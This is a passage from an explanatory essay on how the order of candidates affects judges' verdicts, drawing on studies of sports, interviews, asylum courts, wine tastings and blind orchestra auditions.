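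Newer data on men also show little sign of an effect. In *Start order and medal outcomes*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) examined 580 appearances in men's finals at Olympic Games and World Championships from 2013 to 2024. Some of these appearances are also in the earlier data. They found no significant relationship between starting order and final rank on any of the six apparatus. Across all six apparatus, gymnasts in the first half of the order won 112 medals and those in the second half won 106.

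The exception was the pommel horse, where the second half won 23 medals and the first half 13. Chen and colleagues call this result significant because chance would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. But with six apparatus, as with the seven candidates in California, at least one false positive is fairly likely, with a probability of about 26% if the tests are independent.

An apparent order effect can have another cause, as diving shows. Kramer analysed 3,872 marks from synchronised diving at the 2012 and 2016 Olympics, where a computer sets a random order that stays the same in every round. Marks fell as the competition went on. The judges are supposed to ignore difficulty, but divers save their hardest dives for later rounds and make more mistakes on them. When Kramer took difficulty into account, the decline almost disappeared.

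The same pattern initially made it look as if divers gained from following a high score (assimilation). High marks tended to follow other high marks because both came from the easy early rounds. Within a single round, divers did worse after a high score (contrast). Even fair judges would be expected to produce some negative correlation, because any pair that follows the best pair must be weaker. With eight pairs in random order, the expected correlation is −1/7 (about −0.14), so only a more negative correlation would be evidence of contrast.

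A similar problem may explain why Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner found assimilation in gymnastics at the 2004 Olympics, with scores pulled toward the previous gymnast's score. The order was not random, so strong gymnasts may have followed other strong gymnasts. Neither Rotthoff nor Joustra and colleagues found that a gymnast's score depended on the previous gymnast's score.

### Do jury voting rules help?

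Contests often have rules to limit the influence of a single judge. In gymnastics, officials drop the highest and lowest execution marks and average the rest. This guards against a judge who is biased or careless, but it can't remove an order effect that all the judges share. They watch the gymnasts in the same order, so if each judge is a little too strict with the first gymnast, the average mark will be too low.

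Bindas, Kontek and colleagues (2025), in *Serial Position Effect in Group Decision-Making*, tested several voting rules from music competitions. Groups of 11 to 19 students saw eight landscape pictures for 30 seconds each and ranked them after the last one. After a break of 40 minutes, or five weeks for one group, they ranked the same pictures in a new order and with new labels. Each group's ranking was then calculated under six rules, some of which drop or limit extreme marks, while others exclude whole jurors who disagree with the rest. Bindas and colleagues report that order influenced the results, though not consistently across the rules.

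This experiment can't show how much of the change was due to order. Nobody ranked the pictures twice in the same order, so some students may simply have changed their minds. The new order also reversed the first four pictures and the last four separately, so every picture stayed in its half and the experiment could not detect a general advantage for the second half.

### Rival explanations

One explanation is that judges compare each new performer with the earlier ones and give more weight to the new one's distinctive features. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya trace this idea to the psychologist Amos Tversky. Suppose one skater has a beautiful spin and the next has an unusually high jump. The judge is watching the second skater, so she gives full credit for the jump and thinks less about the lack of an equally beautiful spin. Later performers therefore gain in a strong field, where the distinctive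 features are mostly good, and lose in a weak field, where they are mostly faults.

Another explanation is calibration, or learning how to use the scale. Until judges have learned this, they avoid extreme marks, which Unkelbach and Memmert attribute to a wish to be consistent. Rotthoff adds that this is reasonable when the scale has a maximum. In a field of eight, the first gymnast has a one-in-eight chance of being the best, so a judge who gives her a 10 will probably have no higher mark left for a better gymnast.

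Judges may also remember the first and last performers best, as people do with lists of words. Finally, the later performances may really be better, because performers learn from the earlier ones or try harder after seeing them. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Strong performer who goes first | Weak performer who goes first | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | loses | gains | the judge has seen earlier performers |
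| Calibration | loses | gains | the judge expects more performers |
| Memory | is remembered well | is remembered well | the judge gives marks at the end |
| Better performances | loses | loses | performers can learn from others or try harder |

Bruine de Bruin found that Eurovision marks rose steadily for later performers, whether jurors marked each song after hearing it or waited until the end. Memory does not explain this well, because it should make the first and last singers stand out from those in the middle, and only when jurors wait until the end to give marks. The steady rise fits her suggestion that jurors form their impressions as they go along. Unkelbach and Memmert point out that such first impressions are hard to undo. A juror who thinks "good, but not outstanding" about the first song may start from that verdict at the end of the evening and adjust it too little.

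Better performances could explain part of the rise in marks in live contests, but not the results of experiments with recordings. In the exam videos described earlier, a student's performance was the same whether it was shown first or fifth. Joustra and colleagues also found that female gymnasts who performed later did not get higher difficulty scores. This is weaker evidence, because gymnasts plan their routines in advance and could still perform them better.

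Comparison and calibration are hard to tell apart, since both predict that going first hurts strong performers and helps weak ones. In one experiment, Unkelbach, Memmert and a colleague asked judges to rate a single gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Half the judges expected to see eight performances and half expected only one. Of those who expected one, 57% rated it bad or good, compared with 25% of those who expected eight. Every judge was marking the first performance, so comparison with earlier ones can't explain the difference, and the judges who expected more performances apparently avoided the extreme ratings.

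In another experiment, German football referees judged ten fouls that experts thought had about an even chance of deserving a yellow card. Referees who saw the fouls in match order gave a card for 36% of them, compared with 47% for referees who saw them as unconnected scenes. This also fits calibration, because the referees were stricter when they did not think of the fouls as a series.

Calibration can explain why marks rise on average in elite contests. Most finalists are good by the standards of the marking scale, so judges who hold back high marks at the start hurt nearly everyone who goes early. Calibration should also protect the few weak performers who go early, but the evidence for this outside the laboratory is thin. In the Queen Elisabeth results, pianists from the first half of the week finished in the top four less often than those from the second half (16 against 28) and in the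 middle four more often (27 against 17), as calibration predicts. But they also finished in the bottom four slightly more often (23 against 21), and calibration predicts the opposite. These numbers are too small to reject the theory. Comparison and calibration may also both contribute.

### Ballots and contests compared

Being listed first on a ballot can help because a voter may settle for an early name and never consider the last one. Contest judges have to watch every performer, so the last one does not risk being overlooked in this way. Unlike voters, judges who mark as they go also have a reason to withhold high marks from early performers.

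Like voters, Eurovision viewers pick favourites and do not have to use a marking scale, but they hear the songs one at a time and vote after the last one. In the 2009–2012 finals, they favoured later songs. Picking a favourite is therefore not enough to give the first option an advantage, and being free to stop before considering every option probably matters more. Some viewers may also have tuned in late and missed the first songs, which would favour later ones but would not affect a jury.

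The baking show judges are an exception, because they taste every dish and still favour the first. They rank the dishes instead of marking each one as they go, so they have little reason to judge the early dishes cautiously. That may explain why the first baker is not at a disadvantage, but not the advantage that Reimão and colleagues found. One possibility is that judges remember the first dish better, although memory should help the last dish too.

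## Does the previous applicant change the verdict on the next one?

Interviewers tend to give an applicant lower marks after a strong applicant than after a weak one. This is a contrast effect, like the one Kramer found in diving, but the evidence from interviews is much stronger. Asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires are also a little less likely to say yes just after saying yes, though possibly for a different reason.

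### Interviews for a study grant

Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, analysed 29,466 interviews for a study grant that the German government funds. About 48 first-year students attend each weekend workshop, along with eight evaluators, who are mostly former grant holders. Each evaluator interviews twelve students, one at a time, and gives each a mark from 1 to 10. A mark of 8 or higher counts as a vote to admit. Two evaluators interview each student separately, and a third marks the student in a group discussion. To get the grant, a student needs at least two votes to admit and at least 23 points in total.

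Students and evaluators get ID numbers more or less at random, apart from an effort to balance men and women. A fixed timetable assigns interview slots by ID number, so nobody can deliberately place a strong student after a weak one. The workshops have no quota, and evaluators settle their marks only after meeting all twelve students.

Radbruch and Schiprowski measured the previous student's strength by averaging the marks from the other two evaluators, who had met that student after seeing different people. They did not use the interviewer's own mark because a lenient interviewer gives high marks to everyone, which makes one high mark seem to lead to another.

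When the previous student was one standard deviation stronger on this measure, the next student's mark fell by 0.091 standard deviations, or about 0.16 points out of 10. This drop was about a quarter the size of the 0.349 standard deviations a student gained by being one standard deviation stronger themselves. Both effects are understated because two marks are a rough measure of quality. Correcting for this roughly tripled both and left the ratio between them almost unchanged.

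Students got a yes vote 39% of the time after the previous student got a no, and 33% of the time after a yes. Li and Ding found a gap of about the same size in one of their AI judges.

The effect was larger at a consulting company, where each interviewer usually saw three applicants in a day. In 8,423 interviews, the previous applicant's quality affected the verdict about half as much as the current applicant's own quality. When an interviewer recommended hiring one applicant, the next one's chance of a recommendation fell by 13 percentage points, from an average of 31%.

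The shorter sequences probably explain much of the difference. In the grant interviews, a yes vote lowered the next student's chance by about 10 points early in the weekend, but by only about 3 points in the last three interviews. An interviewer who has met only one or two people has little else to compare the next one with.

### How far back the influence reaches

The table shows how a student's mark in the grant interviews changed when another student in the same sequence was one standard deviation stronger. The changes are in standard deviations of the mark, with standard errors of 0.006 or 0.007. The last column excludes the part of each change that comes from raising the group's average quality.

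| Position of the other student | Total change in the mark | Change beyond the group average |
|---|---|---|
| Four places earlier | −0.046 | −0.013 |
| Three places earlier | −0.035 | 0.000 |
| Two places earlier | −0.055 | −0.021 |
| Just before | −0.091 | −0.062 |
| Just after | −0.029 | +0.006 |
| Two places later | −0.022 | +0.012 |

Even students who came later had some influence on a student's mark, apparently because evaluators compare everyone when they settle their marks at the end. Beyond this general comparison, only the previous two students clearly lowered the mark, and the most recent one had about three times the effect of the one before it.

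The effect of the previous vote fell by about half when an hour or more separated two interviews, and it almost disappeared overnight. Interviewing another student in between seems to weaken the effect more than waiting does. The student immediately before had more influence, even after a gap of more than 90 minutes, than a student two places back whose interview had ended more recently.

The previous applicant's effect also depends on how similar the two applicants are. Radbruch and Schiprowski counted the characteristics, such as gender and field of study, that each student shared with the two students before them. A yes vote for the previous student lowered the next student's chance of a yes by about 8 percentage points when the previous student was the more similar of the two, and by about 2 points when the earlier student was. They suggest that interviewers recall recent and similar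 applicants when they meet a new one, and judge the new one against them. In a simulation, putting dissimilar students next to each other reduced the effect on votes by about 40%.

Experience and training made no detectable difference to the effect. From January 2023 the workshop organisers also warned evaluators about it, gave them the figures of 39% and 33%, and advised them to go through the students in a different order when settling their marks. The effect did not measurably change, although the data could rule out only a reduction of half or more.

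### The gambler's fallacy

People tend to underestimate how often chance produces streaks. In five coin tosses, four heads followed by a tail has the same 1 in 32 chance as heads, tails, heads, tails, heads, but many people think the alternating sequence is more likely. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, argue that this mistake, known as the gambler's fallacy, also affects people who decide real cases. After granting one application, a judge may expect the next to be weak before she has read it.

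Suppose 30% of asylum claims are sound and a judge grants any claim she thinks is more likely sound than not. She hears evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is sound as if it is not. The odds rise from 30:70 to 90:70, a probability of 56%, so she grants the claim. But if she has just granted another claim and wrongly thinks, before hearing the evidence, that this one has only a 20% chance of being sound, the same evidence raises the odds from 20:80 to 60:80, a probability of 43%, and she refuses it. If the evidence were thirty times as likely for a sound claim, the two probabilities would be 93% and 88%, and she would grant the claim either way. The fallacy therefore changes verdicts mainly in close cases.

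Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in three settings. The first was United States immigration courts, where they studied 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 judges. The courts assign cases to judges at random, and each judge takes them in the order they were filed, with a few exceptions. Across all judges, granting one claim lowered the chance that the judge would grant the next by only 0.5 percentage points. But many judges grant or refuse nearly every claim from certain countries, which leaves little room for the previous case to matter. When the researchers left out those judges and looked only at similar cases on the same day, the effect rose to 3.3 points. An effect that large means the order of cases changes about 1.6% of verdicts.

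Asylum verdicts are hard to check because nobody knows the right answers. The second setting, an experiment with loan officers from Indian banks, avoids this problem because it used old loan applications, and the researchers knew which loans had gone bad. Each officer judged six applications per session in random order, knowing that the decisions would not affect any real borrower. When officers earned the same amount for every approval, whether or not the loan had gone bad, approving one loan lowered the chance of approving the next by 8 percentage points. Among officers who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions, the drop was 23 points. Paying for accuracy reduced the drop in this group to about 5 points.

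This experiment has a flaw that could create the same pattern without any bias. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. After a good loan, three of the remaining five are good (60%), compared with four of five (80%) after a bad loan. An officer who judged every loan perfectly would so be 20 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after an approval than after a rejection. Chen and colleagues controlled for whether the current loan was actually good, and the estimates hardly changed.

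The effect probably doesn't come from officers noticing the balance and using it to guess. The researchers had told them that the files came at random from a large pool, and officers with a financial reason to use such a clue showed less of the effect.

The third setting was baseball. When a batter lets a pitch pass, the umpire calls a strike if it went through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. Tracking equipment recorded the location of about 1.5 million such pitches. For pitches in the same place, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their last call had been a strike. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the zone than for obvious ones.

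The effect was at least as strong after obvious calls that the umpire had got right. Umpires had nothing to make up for after those calls, which suggests that they were not just compensating for a doubtful call against one team by favouring it on the next pitch.

### Fallacy, contrast or quota?

A contrast effect or a quota would also make a yes less likely after a yes. Suppose one interviewer rejects a weak applicant, accepts a strong one and then meets Carla, who is borderline. Another accepts the strong applicant, rejects the weak one and then meets Carla. If both have the same limited number of yes votes, Carla's chances are the same with both, because each has used one.

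Carla does worse with the first interviewer under both contrast and the gambler's fallacy. Under contrast, she looks weak next to the strong applicant, while under the gambler's fallacy the interviewer expects someone weaker before she enters the room.

The table extends the example to all four combinations of the last two verdicts. The percentages are invented and show a borderline applicant's chance of a yes. The last column gives the actual change for asylum judges, in percentage points, compared with cases that followed two refusals.

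| Last two verdicts | Quota | Contrast with the last case | Gambler's fallacy | Asylum judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, then no | 50% | 50% | 50% | (baseline) |
| Yes, then no | 45% | 50% | 48% | no clear change |
| No, then yes | 45% | 45% | 45% | −3.7 |
| Yes, then yes | 40% | 45% | 42% | −5.5 |

The asylum results do not fit a quota, because a single recent grant mattered only if it was the latest decision. They fit contrast about as well as they fit the gambler's fallacy. The fallacy predicts a larger drop after two grants than after one, but the difference between the two drops, 5.5 and 3.7 points, could be due to chance. Umpires' calls followed the order that the fallacy predicts. Among loan officers, the two middle rows were reversed, though the sample was small.

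Contrast could also produce the umpires' pattern if people compare the current case with the last two cases rather than only the last one. Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy but say they can't rule out contrast.

A better way to separate the gambler's fallacy from contrast is to compare previous applicants of different quality. Suppose the interviewer accepts someone who only just meets the standard and, on another day, someone outstanding. In the simplest version of the gambler's fallacy, both have the same effect on the next applicant because both were accepted. Under contrast, the outstanding person hurts the next applicant's chances more.

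In the asylum and loan data, the previous case's quality made no difference once Chen and colleagues controlled for its verdict. This supports the gambler's fallacy as the explanation, but only weakly, because their measures of quality were rough. In the interviews, when predecessors had received the same verdict, following one who was one standard deviation stronger lowered an applicant's chance of a yes by 1.7 percentage points for grants and 3.7 at the consulting company.

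The company's marks for separate skills also point to contrast. An applicant's mark for analytical skills fell nearly three times as much after a predecessor with strong analytical skills as after one with strong leadership and teamwork skills. An interviewer who simply expected a weaker applicant next would have no obvious reason to mark down one skill more than another.

Radbruch and Schiprowski also found no sign of the extra effect that the gambler's fallacy predicts after two yes votes in a row, beyond the effect of each vote separately. A more complicated version of the fallacy, in which interviewers hold separate expectations about each skill and each type of applicant, could explain some of these results. Contrast between applicants explains them with fewer assumptions, at least for interviews. The cause is less clear for judges, loan officers and umpires.

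### Balancing the day's marks

Interviewers may also set themselves an informal quota. Simonsohn and Gino proposed this in a 2013 study of about 9,000 admission interviews conducted by 31 interviewers for an MBA programme. They reported that applicants did worse when the interviewer had given high marks to others earlier the same day. In their account, interviewers expect each day's applicants to include the usual mix of good and bad.

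Suppose an interviewer sees four people a day and normally accepts two. One day all four deserve to be accepted. She accepts the first two, worries that she is being too generous, and rejects the others. The next day nobody is very good, and she accepts two people she would otherwise have rejected. Her total for the two days looks normal, but she has made four mistakes.

On this account, a verdict depends on how many good applicants came that day, but not on whether one of them came immediately before. The German grant data show a similar influence from the group as a whole. A student's mark fell by 0.102 standard deviations when the average quality of the other students in the sequence rose by one standard deviation. Radbruch and Schiprowski say that evaluators may be aiming for a certain number of yes votes, or may be learning what standard to expect. Neither explanation would easily account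 for the additional influence of the student just before, so the grant interviews seem to show two effects.

### Parole boards and the order of cases

All these studies depend on the order of cases having little to do with their merits. The Israeli parole study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso is the best-known example of what can go wrong when the two are related. Legal representation and how judges manage their time, two of the rival causes mentioned earlier, could each make the share of favourable rulings fall during a session and recover after a break, even if every ruling was fair.

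Suppose prisoners with a lawyer deserve parole 65% of the time and those without one 5% of the time. If the board hears the prisoners with lawyers first in each session, the rate of favourable rulings will start at 65% and fall to 5%. After the break, a new group with lawyers comes in and the rate returns to 65%. This pattern would appear even if the judge were equally alert all day.

Time management can have a similar effect. Suppose a grant takes 15 minutes and a refusal takes 5, and the judge can guess from the file which a case will be. She has an hour before lunch, and the cases come in this order: grant, refuse, grant, refuse, grant, grant, refuse. The first five take 55 minutes. The sixth would run into lunch, so she postpones it and hears the seventh instead. The morning ends with a refusal and the afternoon starts with a grant, although she has not changed any verdicts.

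Hunger or tiredness may still have affected the real boards, but these examples show that the fall in favourable rulings is not enough to prove it. The pattern also differs from the one in the asylum courts, where a refusal made the next case more likely to succeed. That effect would make long runs of refusals before a break less common.

Asylum judges had much less freedom to rearrange their cases, since they normally heard them in the order of filing. Strong cases could still arrive together, for example after a war drove many people from one country. But that would make grants follow grants, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues also controlled for the time of day and for how often other judges in the same court had recently granted asylum.

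### From one interviewer to a panel

The interviewers, asylum judges, loan officers and umpires in these studies each judged alone. At the consulting company and in the grant programme, a committee then combined three separate assessments of each applicant. Usually only two of the three could be affected by a previous applicant, because the third was either a group discussion or the interviewer's first interview of the day.

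Combining the assessments did not remove the effect. For each of the two previous applicants who got a yes, the next applicant's chance of admission to the grant programme fell by 4.3 percentage points, against an average of 25%. At the company, the chance of a job offer fell by 6 to 7 points, against an average of 29%.

More interviews per applicant would reduce the effect, but slowly. An applicant who has two interviews may have the bad luck to follow a very strong person both times, while someone who has nine will probably follow a mixture. The typical size of this bad luck shrinks with the square root of the number of interviews, so going from two affected interviews to nine reduces it to √(2/9), or 47%, of its former size. Radbruch and Schiprowski similarly estimate that both organisations would need about ten assessments per applicant, instead of three, to halve the effect. As a less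 demanding option, they suggest flagging marks that follow an unusually strong or weak applicant and could change the final decision, so that the committee can discuss those cases or arrange another interview.

This averaging works only because each interviewer has seen different people beforehand. Three interviewers who sit in the same room all day see the same applicants in the same order, as gymnastics judges do, and averaging cannot remove a contrast effect that they share. None of these studies observed such a panel, and discussion among its members could weaken or strengthen the effect.

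## What does blind judging remove, and why does wine tasted blind still show order effects?

Blind judging hides who made a wine, a cake or a recording, but the judge still has to try the entries in some order. A wine judge who can't see the labels can't favour a famous vineyard, but she may still favour the first glass. Similarly, an interviewer in the previous section who didn't know an applicant's name, sex or university would still have met someone strong or weak just before.

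### Identical wines

In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues gave 142 students and local residents in Ontario two to five unlabelled glasses of wine each and asked at the end which was their favourite. Each person got the same wine in every glass, although the tasters expected different wines made from one grape. As with the stockings, there was no difference in quality to find.

People often preferred the first glass, however many they tasted. With two glasses, 22 of 32 people (69%) preferred the first. With four or five, people also often preferred the last glass, and they chose the middle ones least often.

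The researchers used a questionnaire to divide the tasters into a more knowledgeable and a less knowledgeable group. Both groups favoured the first glass, and the knowledgeable tasters did so more strongly when there were two or three glasses. When there were four or five, the knowledgeable tasters also favoured the last glass, but the others did not. Knowing about wine therefore did not protect them from order effects. This is weak evidence about professional judges, though, because each group had only 13 to 24 people for each number of glasses, and the tasters' average age was about 26.

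Mantonakis and colleagues explain both biases with a single process. A taster treats the first wine as her favourite and compares each new wine with her favourite so far. Because the wines are identical, her choice depends only on habit, and the researchers suppose that she keeps her current favourite 70% of the time. With *n* wines, the first must win *n* − 1 comparisons, so its chance of being chosen is 0.7 to the power *n* − 1. The last wine needs to win only one comparison, so its chance is always 30%. The table gives the resulting chances, including those for a tasting of seven wines, which the experiment did not test.

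| Number of wines | First wine wins | Second wine wins | Last wine wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| 4 | 34% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 24% | 10% | 30% |
| 7 | 12% | 5% | 30% |

On this account, novices favour only the first wine because they find it hard to keep comparing and often stay with the favourite they have. The experiment also supports one extra assumption, that a favourite chosen late is harder to beat than one chosen early. Adding this assumption brings the predicted figures close to the observed choices, but the match is only limited support for the account because the researchers picked the percentages to fit the results. The process also predicts that knowledgeable tasters will slightly favour the last of three wines, which they did not.

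### Seven whiskies

Longer tastings at a liquor shop in Wellington, New Zealand, provide a rough test. Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues (2018), in *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky*, analysed 136 tastings that the shop held between 2002 and 2013, usually with seven whiskies and about 30 people. The tasters had a list of all the whiskies except one mystery bottle, but they didn't know the order, and usually the host didn't either.

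People chose the last whisky as their favourite more often than any other and gave it the highest marks, an average of 8.59 out of 10 compared with 8.16 for the middle one. The first whisky got slightly higher marks than the second, but the third and all later ones did better than the first. The comparison process predicts a similar pattern for seven drinks, except that only the fifth and later drinks do better than the first.

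The shop's manager chose the order rather than randomizing it, and he tended to put stronger whiskies later. People liked strong whiskies, but the preference for later ones remained when the researchers controlled for alcohol content and age. Position alone explained about 4% of the variation in marks, compared with 18% for alcohol content. However, the manager may have saved whiskies for the end that were better in ways strength and age don't capture, so this is weaker evidence than the wine experiment.

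Drunkenness seems unlikely to explain the last whisky's advantage, because that whisky was already the favourite when people voted after their first small sips. The advantage remained in their final marks, which they gave after a chance to retry all seven whiskies in any order.

Changing how people taste may reduce order effects more than blinding does. Quigley-McBride and colleagues describe an experiment by Philp and Mantonakis in which a computer guided people through five wines. When it instructed novices to compare the wines closely, or experts to consider each wine separately, both groups had to think harder than usual and their preference for the first and last wines shrank. When the instructions matched their normal habits, the preference remained.

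### How much does one judge's mark vary?

A judge can give the same wine different marks even without an order effect. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, measured this by testing 65 to 70 judges each year at a large contest from 2005 to 2008. Panels of four expert judges tasted 30 wines at a time, including three glasses from the same bottle.

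Only about 10% of the judges placed all three glasses of the same wine in a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked.

These figures don't separate order effects from simple inconsistency. Three glasses in one sequence occupy different positions and usually follow different wines, so position and contrast could explain some of the variation, and inconsistency the rest. A contest could separate the two by serving many judges the same wines twice in one order and then a third time in a new order.

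As with gymnastics panels, averaging the judges' marks reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose each judge's mark is off by about one point at random, and every judge also adds 0.4 points to the last wine. In the average of 30 judges, the random error falls to about 0.18 points (1/√30), but the last wine still gains the full 0.4. Contests therefore need to vary the serving order as well as hide the labels.

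### The first cake on the table

The judges of *The Great British Bake Off* also taste blind, and they favour the first dish on the table, even though the dishes are placed in random order. In the 14 seasons that Reimão and colleagues studied, being tasted first raised a baker's rank by about one place in a field of ten.

Only the first dish benefited. *Order matters in the Great British Bakeoff and Japanese comedy competitions* quotes the study as finding no relationship between order and rank among the other dishes. The advantage also appeared in 13 seasons of the Australian, Canadian, Kenyan, New Zealand, South African and American versions of the programme. Stumm writes in *Sweetest of Studies* that one of the researchers had wondered whether the last dish would suffer because the judges were full or their taste buds were tired, but that it did not.

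This does not fit the process that Mantonakis and colleagues proposed. If the first of ten dishes had a 70% chance of surviving each of nine comparisons, it would win only 4% of the time, and the last dish would have a large advantage. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the baking judges rank every dish, whereas the wine tasters only had to name a favourite. Another is that people experience the first food they sample most strongly, a finding by sensory scientists that Mantonakis and colleagues cite. The whisky drinkers had beer and water between whiskies to clear their palates, which may have weakened any advantage this gave the first whisky.

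Taste alone can't explain order effects, because *Order matters in the Great British Bakeoff and Japanese comedy competitions* also describes an advantage for going first in a contest without food. In a Japanese television show, ten comedy acts drew lots for their order, and 100 viewers voted after each act on whether it deserved to be broadcast. Arai and Okazawa found that the first act's share of the vote was about 9.3% higher than that of acts in the middle, and the last act's about 3.1% higher. They suggest that judges give early acts a default verdict, which helps those acts when many get through, as five of the ten did here. This would be a form of calibration in which the cautious verdict is yes.

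### Orchestra auditions behind a screen

The best-known evidence for blind judging comes from American orchestras. Until the 1970s, music directors largely chose the players themselves, often from the male students of a few teachers, and women made up less than 10% of new players in the leading orchestras. Most major orchestras then began to put a screen between the candidate and the jury, at least in the first round. Some also laid a carpet to muffle footsteps, and where there was none, the personnel manager might ask a woman to take off her shoes and then make the footsteps for her.

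Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, collected the audition records of eight orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians from the late 1950s to 1995. Women did slightly better than men in auditions with at least one open round and slightly worse in completely blind ones. This could suggest that the screens hurt women, but Goldin and Rouse thought that blind auditions might instead have attracted more women of lower ability, though they could not show this directly.

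They therefore compared musicians who had played both with and without a screen. The table gives the percentage who got through each round. The last column is the change for women when a screen was used, minus the change for men, in percentage points.

| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen | Relative change for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, no semifinal to follow | 28.6 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 22.5 | +11.6 |
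| First round before a semifinal | 20.0 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Semifinal | 38.5 | 56.8 | 36.8 | 29.5 | −25.6 |
| Final | 23.5 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 13.3 | +28.1 |

The first row is the source of the famous claim that a screen makes a woman 50% more likely to advance, since 28.6% is about one and a half times 19.3%. The critical article *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* notes that the study had 1,388 citations and that *The Guardian* repeated the figure. But the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so a gain of 9.3 points could fairly easily be due to chance.

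The evidence from finals is thinner still. Goldin and Rouse reported that a screen made a woman several times more likely to win, but their table includes only 67 performances in finals. Among women, four of 17 won with a screen and two of 23 without one. Among men, none of 12 won with a screen and two of 15 without one. If two of the four women who won with a screen had lost, most of the apparent effect for women would have disappeared.

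A fuller analysis that also accounted for the year, the instrument and the size of the field gave similar results. Relative to men, women gained 11 percentage points in first rounds without a semifinal (standard error 7) and 33 points in finals (standard error 18), but lost 24 points in semifinals (standard error 13). Each estimate is less than two standard errors from zero. The estimate for the chance of getting the job was about one point, with an equally large standard error.

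Goldin and Rouse suggest that a preference for women explains the semifinal result. A jury that wanted more women in the final could favour them only if it could see who was playing. If so, the screen removed a bias in favour of women in that round and a bias against them in the others. This is possible, but Goldin and Rouse proposed it after seeing the result, and a theory that allows bias in either direction is hard to refute with so few cases.

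They also used the membership lists of 11 orchestras from 1970 to 1996. They estimated that adopting a screen raised the chance that a new player was a woman by 7.5 percentage points, but this estimate was not statistically significant either. Women's share of new players had grown from about 10% to 35%, so an effect of that size would account for 30% of the increase (7.5 of 25 points).

The study drew strong criticism in 2019, when the statistician Andrew Gelman objected to its large standard errors and could not at first work out where the 50% came from. The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) reports Goldin's reply that the figure came from looking only at people who had auditioned both with and without a screen. The article is right both to accept Gelman's criticism and to point out that noisy data don't prove that the screen had no effect or that there was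 no discrimination. Goldin and Rouse had warned about the large standard errors and the semifinals, but their conclusion gave the 50% without a margin of error. Nobody else can check the audition records, because they are confidential.

### Which musicians does a screen help?

A later French study, *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (Parodi, Périvier and colleagues, 2024), suggests that asking whether screens help women may be too simple. It uses records of 322 hiring competitions at 13 French orchestras between 2001 and 2021 to compare women with men, screened rounds with open ones, and instruments with different proportions of women. The flute and harp, for example, are mostly played by women, and the trombone and tuba mostly by men.

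They left out first rounds, where the standard of playing varies widely, and any round that followed an open one, because the jury's bias might already have affected who advanced. They also kept only one performance per musician, leaving 1,339.

When a screen hid the players from the jury, women were more likely than men to advance on instruments that men usually play, and the reverse was true for instruments that women usually play. Parodi and colleagues think that musicians whose instrument is unusual for their sex have had to be exceptionally good to get that far. When the jury could see the players, it tended to choose the sex that usually plays the instrument.

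In open rounds, a 10% increase in the proportion of women who play an instrument multiplied a woman's odds of success, relative to a man's, by 1.47. Suppose a man and a woman each have a 30% chance of getting through on one instrument. On another instrument, where the proportion of women is 10% higher, the woman's chance would be about 39% if the man's were still 30%.

If juries in other countries behave the same way, a screen should help female trombonists and male flautists, and hurt male trombonists and female flautists. The screen's average effect across all instruments could then be close to zero even if it changed many decisions. This pattern might also explain some of the inconsistency in the American results, though Goldin and Rouse's data are too sparse to tell.

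The French study assumes that a jury can't recognise a player's sex by ear and that its verdicts on screened players reflect quality alone. The first assumption is plausible, since Goldin and Rouse note that candidates play set excerpts for only 5 to 10 minutes and that jurors who try to guess who is playing usually find they are wrong. Hiding a name works less well for written work, because academic reviewers can often identify the author of an anonymous paper from its style, methods and references. This may matter when an AI judge reads another model's answer.

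The second assumption is less secure, because a jury that can't see the candidates still hears them one after another. In the American data, screened first rounds had about 40 candidates and open ones had 26. A violinist who followed a brilliant player could suffer from the contrast whether or not the jury could see them. Goldin and Rouse compared screened rounds with open ones but didn't compare early players with late ones, so their results can't show how large such effects were.

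### Anonymous job applications

Employers can similarly remove names and other personal details from applications. This protects applicants from a prejudiced reader, but it also removes any advantage a reader was giving to a disadvantaged group.

An Australian government trial of more than 2,000 managers found that hiding applicants' sex made women less likely to reach the shortlist, according to Independent Women's *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019). Reason's *Junk science* describes the trial as a large randomised study, published by a team of behavioural economists in 2017. Both outlets used it to argue against the orchestra study, but the two findings are compatible, since the managers may have favoured women where earlier juries had favoured men.

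Hiding applicants' names can raise or lower women's chances of being shortlisted. In an invented example, suppose managers who ignored sex would shortlist 40% of the men and 40% of the equally qualified women. At one employer, managers who can see names shortlist 34% of the women, so anonymity raises women's chances by 6 percentage points. At another, managers who can see names are trying to recruit more women and shortlist 46% of them, so anonymity lowers their chances by 6 points. An employer would need to know which way its managers lean before it could predict the effect.

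Removing personal details can also make the remaining information harder to interpret. A manager who knows that an applicant took three years off to look after children may judge a short list of achievements more generously than a manager who sees only the list. In that case anonymity would hurt the applicant without removing any prejudice.

Anonymous applications don't prevent order effects either. A manager who reads 50 of them in a row may still compare each one with the one before, or become stricter along the way. If everyone reads them in alphabetical order by surname, the same people will always come first, even though their names are hidden.

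### Hiding the judge

Figure skating used a different kind of anonymity, which hid who gave each mark. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a Russian pair narrowly beat a Canadian pair, and a French judge then said she had come under pressure to vote for the Russians. The Canadians later received a second gold medal. The International Skating Union replaced its scoring system and introduced this anonymity, which it ended in 2016.

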